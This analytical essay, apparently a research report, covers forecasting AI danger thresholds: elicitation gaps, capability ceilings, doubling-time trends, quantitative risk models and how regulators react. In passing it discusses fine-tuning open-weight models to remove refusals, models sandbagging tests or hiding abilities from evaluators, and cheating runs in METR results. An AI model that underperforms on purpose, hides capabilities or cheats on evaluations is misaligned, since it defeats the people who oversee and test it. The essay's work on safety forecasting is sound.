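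Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer. The released model had scored zero on one of these tests solely because it refused. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests. In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough to be noise, and none of the other methods the company tried added more than four percentage points. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which specialised training did little to fix.

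The comparison with o3 helped OpenAI decide to release the model. The study is weaker as evidence for a ceiling. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have fallen short of the maximum, including limited training data and simple scaffolding, and they had only the techniques of 2025. Someone who downloads gpt-oss in 2028 will be able to use three more years of research.

Few developers have published anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines reported a narrower study of Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found no substantial increase in capability. The *Inkling Model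 Card* (2026) describes these versions as a way to estimate latent capability with the safeguards removed. But Thinking Machines doesn't report training them to become better at dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the result is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

If a developer doesn't test malicious fine-tuning, the ceiling has to allow for what it could add. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tried different prompts and allowed ten attempts at each hacking task, but did no malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include such fine-tuning. A single expert could make that assumption irrelevant by publishing a modified version for everyone else to download.

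A strong attempt that finds nothing should lower the ceiling, but only modestly. Take the earlier distribution for *G*, with its median of 2 doublings, and suppose a worst-case study finds no gain over the first score. The forecaster judges that such a study would find no gain 80% of the time if the eventual gap is below 2 doublings and 40% of the time if it is above. The chance of a gap above 2 then falls from 50% to 33%, and the 95th percentile of *G* falls from 4.6 doublings to 4.1. These numbers are illustrative, but the 40% is the most important because it has to include the chance that the technique that closes the gap doesn't exist yet, which no amount of effort before release can reduce to zero.

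### Whether a test can support an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that current evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. They add that models can learn from material they read during a task, a problem that fine-tuning studies don't remove. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks along the way and complete the whole task.

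Their objection is less absolute for misuse than for AI systems acting on their own. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess what people can get a model to do, which is the relevant limit for misuse, if the evaluators were better than attackers at getting the model to do it. But a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no evaluator found. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

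According to Redwood Research, testers used as stand-ins have to be at least as dangerous as the people or models they replace. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, might be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to use a product. The comparison holds only for a fixed model in fixed conditions, so the developer has to repeat the test as scaffolding and training methods improve. It also has to keep the weights secure, or it can't respond to what a later test reveals. If it publishes the weights, the testers would have to match the entire machine learning research community, which Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't arrange.

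To address sandbagging, the developer needs a separate argument that either the model is unlikely to underperform on purpose or fine-tuning would remove the behaviour. Researchers can test the second claim on models they have trained to underperform, but a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently to fine-tuning.

A forecaster can reply to Barnett and Thiergart that a ceiling doesn't have to be a proof, as long as such ceilings fail about as often as they are supposed to. This reply works in the ordinary case, where people keep improving familiar kinds of technique and publish what they find. But the reply depends on a track record that hardly exists yet, and a short one would not help much. If the true failure rate were 20%, there would still be an 11% chance that ten independent ceilings all held.

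The reply doesn't cover a model that hides its abilities. The ceiling is a forecast of what people will have demonstrated, and it could be exactly right while a sandbagging model was capable of far more. A risk model about autonomous systems therefore needs an extra term for ability that testers never see, and forecasters have no record of past cases from which to estimate it.

For misuse, the ceiling depends on who controls the weights. A developer that keeps them secure and retests every six months needs a ceiling that holds only until the next test, which was 2.9 doublings in the illustration. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model later, so the forecast has to use the eventual ceiling of 4.6 doublings.

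## Dating a threshold crossing and testing the forecast

A ceiling applies to one set of weights, but developers keep releasing better models, any of which may let someone reach the danger level. To date the crossing, a forecaster has to combine the gap with the trend across models.

### Converting a gap into months

Suppose the first-test scores of the newest models double every *d* months, and the danger level is *L* doublings above the latest score. If first tests captured everything the models could do, the crossing would come after *L* × *d* months. If every model's capability is actually *G* doublings above its first-test score, only *L* − *G* doublings remain, and the crossing comes after (*L* − *G*) × *d* months. The gap makes the crossing *G* × *d* months earlier. For example, with a gap of two doublings and a doubling time of four months, the crossing comes eight months earlier.

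For example, if the latest first-test score is 4 hours and the danger level is 64 hours, the level is four doublings away. With *d* at 4 months, the floor alone gives a crossing at month 16, and a gap of two doublings brings it forward to month 8. If *G* instead has the distribution from the ceiling example, with a median of 2 doublings and a 95th percentile of 4.6, the median date is still month 8. But there is an 8% chance that the models have already crossed the level, and a 10% chance that they won't cross it until after month 11.8.

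All these dates fall before month 16, because the gap can't be negative. If the trend holds and the first score isn't inflated, the date calculated from the floor is the latest one possible. Using it as the central estimate will almost always put the crossing too late.

If newer models have larger gaps than older ones, capability grows faster than first-test scores do, so the measured trend is too shallow as well as too low. With a gap that starts at *G* and widens by *k* doublings a month, the crossing comes in (*L* − *G*)/(1/*d* + *k*) months. If *k* is 0.05, again for illustration, the crossing in the example moves only from month 8 to month 6.7. For a danger level ten doublings away, it moves from month 32 to month 26.7, so a growing gap matters most in long-range forecasts. UK AISI found a steeper cybersecurity trend at larger token budgets, which is some evidence that the gap is growing.

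### Which doubling time to use

METR and UK AISI publish the most widely used doubling times for AI systems. METR tracks the 50% time horizon on software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses cybersecurity tasks and an 80% success rate, and recalculates METR's trend at 80%.

| Trend | Doubling time | Value of a two-doubling gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 12.9 months |
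| METR, 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 8.6 months |
| METR, 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 5.8 months |
| METR at 80% success, late 2024 onwards, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 16 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |

Depending on the trend, the same gap corresponds to anywhere from about 6 to 16 months, so the choice of trend matters about as much as the size of the gap.

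METR's figures depend partly on which tasks it uses. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for the old GPT-4 models went down and those for recent models went up. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The January figures also predate METR's correction of a statistical error in March. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that correction and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

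AISI's February estimate of the doubling time looked robust at the time, because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out models one at a time tests how much the fit depends on each past result, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

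The pace of progress may also have changed recently. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic examining internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

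If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the floor date in the example would move from month 16 to month 8, and the date with a two-doubling gap would move from month 8 to month 4. A faster trend brings both dates forward and shortens the time between them. A forecaster who is unsure about the pace should therefore draw *d* and *G* together in each simulated future rather than subtracting a fixed eight months from every date.

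The trends also describe some kinds of work better than others. METR updated its capability measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A doubling time from coding tests is therefore better suited to forecasting when models will reach a danger level such as breaking into a computer than one such as directing a research programme.

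Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores are far too high, even for AI research. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, correcting for it would move the forecast date about 20 months later, which more than offsets the eight months by which the elicitation gap moves it earlier.

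Part of that difference comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for someone new to the project, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. His comparison is a reason to define the danger level on the same scale as the scores. If experts set it at "a week of real work inside a company", the forecaster has to convert that into a test score before using the trend, and the forecast should include the uncertainty in that conversion.

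Noise in a single score can also be larger than the gap. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. On the same conversion, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by at least 18 months depending on whether cheating counts as failure or success. A forecaster should start from a trend line fitted to several models, because a line that starts from the latest score carries that score's whole error into the date.

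### Potential and demonstrated capability

The shift of *G* × *d* applies to potential capability, meaning what someone could get out of the best existing model. It assumes they can close the whole gap on the day of release. If known methods could close only one of the two doublings, an attacker would be four months ahead of the trend that day, not eight.

Demonstrated capability is the best result anyone has shown, and it depends on how quickly testers close the gap. Whether an old model with improving elicitation can overtake the first scores of newer ones depends on how fast testers close the gap relative to how fast new models improve. The derivation assumes that new models arrive continuously and that every model's gap closes along the saturating curve used for the ceiling.

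1. A model released *a* months ago had a first score *a*/*d* doublings below that of today's newest model.
2. Since then, testers have raised its score by *G*(1 − exp(−*a*/*τ*)) doublings.
3. Its lead over the newest model's first score is therefore *h*(*a*) = *G*(1 − exp(−*a*/*τ*)) − *a*/*d*.
4. For a brand-new model, the lead is zero and changes at a rate of *G*/*τ* − 1/*d*. This rate only falls with age, so unless *G*/*τ* exceeds 1/*d*, no older model ever gets ahead.
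5. If it does exceed 1/*d*, the lead is largest when (*G*/*τ*)exp(−*a*/*τ*) = 1/*d*, which gives an age of *τ* ln(*Gd*/*τ*).
6. Putting that age into *h* and multiplying by *d* gives the lead in months: *Gd* − *τ* − *τ* ln(*Gd*/*τ*).

When *G* is 2 doublings and *τ* is 6 months, a *d* of 4 gives a lead of 8 − 6 − 6 ln(8/6), or 0.3 months. A *d* of 12 gives a lead of 24 − 6 − 6 ln 4, or 9.7 months.

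| Doubling time | Age of the model with the best score | Lead of demonstrated capability over the trend | Lead of potential capability over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 months | 0.3 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 5.1 months | 2.9 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 8.3 months | 9.7 months | 24 months |

At the pace of recent years, published records would show almost none of the gap. New models replace old ones before anyone has finished exploring them, so the best demonstrated score stays close to the first-test trend even though potential capability is eight months ahead of it. A smooth trend therefore doesn't show that the gap is small.

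The formula probably overstates the lead of older models. In the formula, each gap closes as the model ages, but a new technique arrives on one date and may improve the newest model as much as an old one.

The elicitation lag matters more when new models arrive slowly, and most when they stop arriving. Suppose developers pause just after the newest model is first tested, and testers keep working on it. With the same *G* and *τ*, its best demonstrated score rises by 0.8 doublings in the first three months. A trend of one doubling every four months would have added 0.75, so the published record over those months would look much the same as it would without a pause. A danger level 1.5 doublings above the last first-test score would become visible 8.3 months into the pause, although the model could have reached it from the start.

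Open-weight models raise a similar problem because nobody can recall them. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. At four months per doubling, the recent model's lag is 1 to 1.75 doublings. In the illustration, users would close that gap 4 to 12 months after the model's release. The downloaded weights would then match the first test score of the best closed model available at that release. The frontier would have advanced by then, but the downloaded copies would still be in use. A forecast should therefore give open-weight models their own danger date.

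### Counting elicitation once

Published trends already include a lot of elicitation. Before METR measures a model, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. As scaffolds improve, each new model's first score benefits, so part of the slope that METR reports comes from better scaffolds. A forecaster who adds the full gap between a bare model and the best known set-up to the trend counts that improvement twice.

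The error can affect both the level and the slope. Suppose that good elicitation adds two doublings to what a bare model can do, and that the testers' set-up already captures one of them. Adding two doublings to the published score puts the model one doubling too high, which makes the danger date four months too early if capability doubles every four months. Now suppose that bare models improve by 1/6 of a doubling a month and elicitation adds another 1/12, so the published trend is 1/4 of a doubling a month, or a doubling every four months. A forecaster who adds a separate trend of 1/12 for post-training enhancements gets a doubling every three months. For a danger level four doublings away, that mistake moves the floor date from month 16 to month 12.

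With AISI's cybersecurity trend, however, a forecaster has good reason to add the gains from larger token budgets, because the trend leaves them out. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

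To avoid double counting, the forecaster can define the gap relative to the set-up behind the trend.

1. Write down the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts behind each score in the trend.
2. If the set-up stayed fixed, measure *G* from that set-up to the best one now known.
3. If the set-up improved over time, use only gains that people found after each model's published score. For METR's software tasks, the comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that better-known scaffolds add little.
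4. Leave out any separate growth rate for enhancements unless the trend comes from a fixed set-up.
5. Add *G* to the trend for some older models, and compare the result with the best score anyone later got from the same weights. If the sum is usually too high even for models that people kept testing, the forecast probably counts some elicitation twice.

A change of testing software can also look like a gap. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new systems, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old system to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are about 0.6 and 0.4 of a doubling, and each model's old and new intervals overlap. Retests in a different system can't reliably detect a gap much smaller than that.

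### Carrying the band into a risk model

A crossing date treats danger as a switch that turns on at one level, but in most risk models the probability of harm rises gradually with capability. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating that rise in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow six steps:

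1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose benchmarks whose tasks resemble the stages of the attack, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a given task were the hardest one the AI could solve.
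6. Combine the answers by simulation.

In the fifth step, the experts consider about five capability levels for each quantity. They first estimate alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and give a range as well as a best guess. A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, which is much stricter than METR's 50% time horizon. A forecaster who uses a 50% score as the input would therefore put the model at too high a level.

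In the sixth step, each simulation run draws one expert and takes values for all the quantities from that expert's distributions. Drawing a new expert for each quantity would produce combinations of views that no single expert holds.

The method treats the benchmark score as accurate. A band replaces that single score with several levels, each weighted by the probability that attackers can reach it by a given date. In this illustration, testers have demonstrated the lowest level.

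| Highest level attackers can reach | Probability | Chance of serious harm in a year at that level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated level | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| One level higher | 0.3 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Two levels higher | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.4% |

The floor alone gives 1%, less than a third of the total. More than half of the risk comes from the highest level, though it has only a one in five chance of being correct. The weights also change over time. If a year of better elicitation moved them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the risk would be 5.2% even if no one released a new model.

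The simulation should draw one capability level for each simulated future and use it for every stage of the attack. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the model is equally likely to be at its floor, where each stage succeeds 20% of the time, or one level higher, where each succeeds 60% of the time. Using one level throughout gives an overall success rate of (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴)/2, or 6.6%. Drawing the level separately for each stage gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, because it allows the same model to be at its floor in one stage and a level higher in another, which no real model would be.

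Murray and colleagues recognise this problem but leave it for future work. They expect that once a network of risk models includes the chance of under-elicitation, its influence "would dominate any other parameter", because it makes all the estimates too low together. A shared draw also helps with a difficulty that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current risk models assume that none are. Drawing one level for all the parameters captures much of the correlation without 45 separate estimates.

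The expert answers could reintroduce double counting. SaferAI encourages its experts to infer what else a model could do if it solved a particular task. Some experts may already allow for attackers with better tools than the testers had, and the band would then add the same allowance again. The question should specify that the level is the most the attacker can get out of the model, with all elicitation included.

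The harm estimates are also much harder to check than the band. SaferAI changed three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and it checked whether he would notice implausible numbers, not whether the original numbers were right. Jackson and colleagues report that damage figures for past incidents vary widely between sources, and that attacks carried out without AI, which supply the baseline, will become harder to identify. A forecaster should publish the band separately from the harm estimates so that people can at least test the band.

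### Testing the band on past data

A forecaster can test a band before relying on it by making the forecast as if from an earlier date. The forecaster chooses a cut-off, discards everything published after it, refits the trend and the gap, and draws bands for three, six and twelve months later. The forecaster then counts how many later results fell inside the bands, moves the cut-off and repeats the process. The forecaster needs to count retests of old weights and first scores of new models separately. Otherwise, a trend that is too slow and a gap that is too large could cancel out and make the band look accurate.

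A test of a forecast on past data has to exclude corrections published after the simulated forecast date. METR's January 2026 revision cut the time horizon of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. If a test simulates a forecast from late 2025 but uses the revised scores, it includes a steeper trend than the data available then showed.

With twenty independent 95% ceilings, three or more would fail by chance about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time. But four failures caused by a single new technique aren't independent, so they count as closer to one failure than to four.

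Counting failures alone rewards a forecaster for setting absurdly high ceilings. The pinball loss that Zhang and colleagues used avoids this. For a 95% ceiling, the penalty is 0.95 for each doubling by which a result is above the ceiling and 0.05 for each doubling by which it is below. A forecaster whose ceilings are always ten doublings too high has an average penalty of 0.5. A forecaster with nineteen ceilings that are two doublings too high and one that a result exceeds by a doubling has an average of 0.14, which is much better despite the failure.

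Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran one of the few published tests of this kind on AI benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's scores. Their preferred method used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people comparing pairs of answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. Its typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the score directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a combined benchmark score reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the necessary data weren't available for enough frontier models.

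Some of the test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that this is little evidence about longer forecasts. They also measured the average error, which doesn't show whether a 95% interval contains 95% of results.

A February 2025 paper used the method to make two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast was based on results from the paper's own simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast also included the best public results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

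| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Date of reaching 90%, low | Date of reaching 90%, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Better elicitation moved the crossing date by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified and by six on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench shift was smaller because people had put little effort into that benchmark by then. If so, forecasters shouldn't use the six-month shift to limit the ceiling.

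OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 put the best published score at 80.9%. That was within the forecast range and about six points below the high forecast, although Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts were too cautious. The result only weakly supports the method, because the range was 33 points wide and had no probability attached. The benchmark's faulty tests also complicate the comparison. If they limit honest scores to about 84%, reaching the forecast scores of 87% and 90% would have required leaked answers or lucky guesses.

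### When a band has failed

AISI's successive estimates of the doubling time show a forecast failing repeatedly. The February estimate was much shorter than the November one, and the next two notable models still exceeded the February trend. All the errors were in the same direction, which is a reason to change the growth model instead of only widening the uncertainty band around the old trend.

Forecasts can also predict progress that is too fast. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compares this with an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which is itself extrapolated from an index. A forecaster who checks only whether results exceed the band's upper limit would miss this error, so the test should also count how often results fall below the band's median.

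An interval can also be so wide that it excludes almost nothing. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033 for AI agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. That range may have accurately reflected their uncertainty, but almost any plausible result would have fallen within it. With the cheating runs discarded, METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol covers almost ten doublings, which is more than three years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

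Some ceilings hold only because no test can measure above them. In the earlier illustration, the ceiling one year after a first score of 4 hours was 61 hours, but METR's task set from January 2026 can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Testing that ceiling requires longer tasks, and someone has to keep running them on the old weights. Without both, a year in which the ceiling held should count as missing data.

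## Modelling when regulators and the public react

Regulators can react only to what they believe AI systems can do, whereas the band describes what people can get the systems to do. The response model should therefore take people's beliefs as its input, so that true capability affects the response only through the evidence that reaches people, such as test results and incidents.

Beliefs can also run ahead of capability, so the forecast has to allow for a measure that arrives before the danger does.

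### The steps from a test to a measure

When a published evaluation prompts the response, six things have to happen in order.

1. Someone tests the model. A developer can use a new model internally for months before any outsider sees it.
2. Someone publishes the result. The developer may hold it back or cut it down, as Anthropic did with METR's 2026 report on its internal data.
3. Officials and the public notice the result and believe it.
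4. The published capability reaches the trigger level, where the forecast assumes that officials start work.
5. A government or company adopts a measure.
6. The measure takes effect. A law may give companies a year to comply, and a voluntary pledge may change nothing.

The response lag covers only the last two steps. A forecaster should estimate the other delays separately because different things shorten them. A rule that requires outside testing before release would shorten the first two steps, while emergency powers would shorten the fifth. An incident can make the first two steps unnecessary, since people can see a hospital's computers fail without reading a report.

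For the third step, a simple assumption is that officials' beliefs move towards the published evidence at a steady rate. If *y* is the published capability and *b* is what officials believe, then

d*b*/d*t* = *κ*(*y* − *b*),

where *κ* is the share of the difference that they close each month. When *y* rises steadily, *b* ends up 1/*κ* months behind it. With *κ* at 0.2 (an illustrative value), officials are always five months behind. If published capability doubles every four months, that is 1.25 doublings. If it doubles every two months, officials are still five months behind, but the difference grows to 2.5 doublings. Faster progress therefore makes officials more wrong even if they learn as quickly as before.

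Real beliefs probably change suddenly, when a product or an incident makes people pay attention. The formula is more suitable for specialists who follow the evidence continuously than for a legislature.

Officials can also misread a failed test. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass a test 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.08/0.88, or 9%. If poor elicitation means a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 15%. Officials who treat the failure as proof of safety put the chance at zero. Forecasters should use whichever reading they expect officials to make, even if it is wrong.

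### How far published research trails the frontier

Officials who rely on academic papers will often read about old models. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, measured how old these models were in 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the test took place. The comparison used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

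The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and this gap widened by about four points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

These figures depend heavily on guessed test dates. Most papers don't state when the test took place, so the researchers usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if the assumed delay is zero days and 3.83 if it is 365. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52. Papers that state a date may also differ from the rest, since 28% of the medical papers stated one, compared with 5% of the coding papers.

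The gap between the tested models and the frontier is larger by the time a paper is published, because better models come out in the meantime. Measured at publication, the average gap was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 points in April 2026. GPT-4o was still the most common model in papers published in early 2026.

How a model is set up can also lower its score, and papers often don't report the set-up. Among papers whose full text the researchers could read, only 21.2% of those testing a reasoning model stated whether its reasoning mode was on, and only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had any. To illustrate the possible effect, the researchers took an 80.8% score on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, including an older model, no tools and no scaffolding, which reduced it to 9.9%. The result is rough, because six of the nine steps are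 estimates and the other three also involve a change of model.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, so a reader could easily take an old result for a current limit. However, the audit didn't find that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. It also didn't measure what officials read or whether any paper changed a policy. Governments with their own testing institutes may know much more than the academic literature shows. A forecast could therefore assume a short delay for specialists and a longer one for legislators, and use the longer one whenever the response needs a new law.

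### Whether society reacts at all

Many older stories about AI risk include no response from regulators. In some, a small team builds a dangerous system in secret, so regulators have nothing to react to. In others, the warnings are public and people ignore them. In one scenario from 2022, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and drops out of the news as quickly as an oil spill.

Events in 2023 gave reason to doubt these stories. Leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction, Congress held hearings, Britain hosted an international summit, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. AI had done little serious harm by then and had hardly affected the economy. Proponents argue that if governments reacted this much to weak systems, they will react more as systems get stronger, because people think ahead and listen to experts, and capabilities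 will probably improve visibly over several years. One proponent gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by AI systems before 2035.

Critics accepted that they had underestimated the reaction but disputed how far it could be extrapolated. The summit's declaration was vague and barely mentioned losing control of AI. People already worried about AI risk had done much to bring about the events of 2023, so those events don't show what happens without such pressure. Governments could also pass mostly sensible rules but leave a large exemption for open-weight models. And if AI went from impressive to dangerous within months, a response that would be adequate over ten years could come too late.

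Proponents replied that they were predicting a direction, and that rules written while AI had little effect on daily life are weak evidence of what later rules will be. They also worried that governments would act hastily and badly, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody infringed copyright.

Later events support part of each side's case. AI has kept governments' attention, so a forecast that assumes no reaction now needs a special reason, such as secrecy or extreme speed. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which shows that a measure can disappear while the technology continues to improve. A response model should therefore assign separate probabilities to attention, adoption and lasting effect.

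### What regulators can see in existing models

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that limits danger directly. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*F*′] exp(−*S*),

where *F* is capability and *F*′ is how fast it grows. The function *h* gives the danger of operating a model at that level, *k* gives the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The regulator caps *λ* at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry. When development reaches the cap, the lab has to slow down and move the freed computing power into safety research.

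This regulator sees the true hazard and knows *h* and *k*, but it doesn't know how productive safety research is, which affects how long the cap delays development. The delay is 12 months at the productivity Gan assumes, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. In practice, outside assessors would have to measure the hazard, and Gan acknowledges that the model idealizes this. The scenario's figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and reflect its judgments.

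With Gan's fitted values in the formula, the hazard would pass the cap at month 13.1 of an 18-month period if there were no regulation. A regulator that notices one month late finds the hazard at 1.4 times the cap, and one that notices three months late finds it at 3.8 times. A regulator whose estimate is always half the true value would act 1.8 months late. Most of the danger comes near the end of the period, so a delay that hardly matters in the first year becomes serious in the last few months.

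Other rules in the same model need less information than the hazard cap. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research, officials need to see how a lab uses its chips. To enforce a pause, they need to see that training has stopped. These rules fix the dates and let the risk vary, while the cap does the reverse.

A late response can even increase the risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and the regulator orders a 12-month pause. A pause that begins at the start of the period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing and the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model stays in operation for the whole year. In another version, where safety research becomes more productive over time but its results fade, a 12-month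 pause can keep the hazard under a looser cap of 0.15 only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. A forecaster therefore can't work out how much good a response will do from its date alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how governments respond to evidence of cheating. Two countries agree to stop advancing their AI systems, and inspectors look for secret work. They make discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. If one country cheats and the other has *w* months in which it can still respond, the chance of a discovery in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). The governments see only the inspectors' findings, not the true hazard. These findings are always correct, so the model includes delays and missed cases but no false alarms.

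In the example, at the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up. With *m* at 0.032, the chance of discovering its secret work in time is 32%. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so after two years the country would need only 5.74 months, and the same inspections would have a 17% chance of discovering the work in time. The time needed to restart development reduces *w* further. Gan assumes an immediate restart, which makes cooperation sustainable until month 18.9. If restarting took three months, cooperation would end within the first year.

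Discovery doesn't guarantee a response either. In Gan's game, the country that kept its promise restarts only if the strategic value it expects to recover exceeds the extra cost and risk of racing. In the illustrative example, these are 1.2 and 0.8, so it restarts. If it valued survival, apart from strategic control, four times as much, the second figure would rise to 1.4 and it would keep waiting. Forecasters who assume officials act as soon as they know about a danger leave out the decision whether to respond.

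In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Fixed dates like these are easy to put into a forecast and may suit a law that has already passed. For anything else, the forecast would contain the same response whether capability doubles every two months or every year.

In Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, investment grows faster once people notice AI's potential, so the reaction is part of the forecast rather than an outside assumption. A forecaster can model regulators' reactions the same way, but can't reuse the timing, because an investor can act alone and profits from being early, while a regulator may need a legislature's agreement. The same impressive result could prompt both reactions, and the extra investment would then bring forward the date when AI becomes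 dangerous while officials are still writing the rules.

A regulator that never sees the true risk needs a way to estimate it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose one for AI systems already in use. They define risk as expected harm, which means the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Nobody can observe that directly, so their software infers it from the system's behaviour in a repeated cycle:

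1. It predicts the system's next interactions with its surroundings.
2. It compares the prediction with what happened.
3. It estimates whether a change in the risk from the data, the hardware or the model could explain the difference.
4. It updates its estimates and makes a new prediction.

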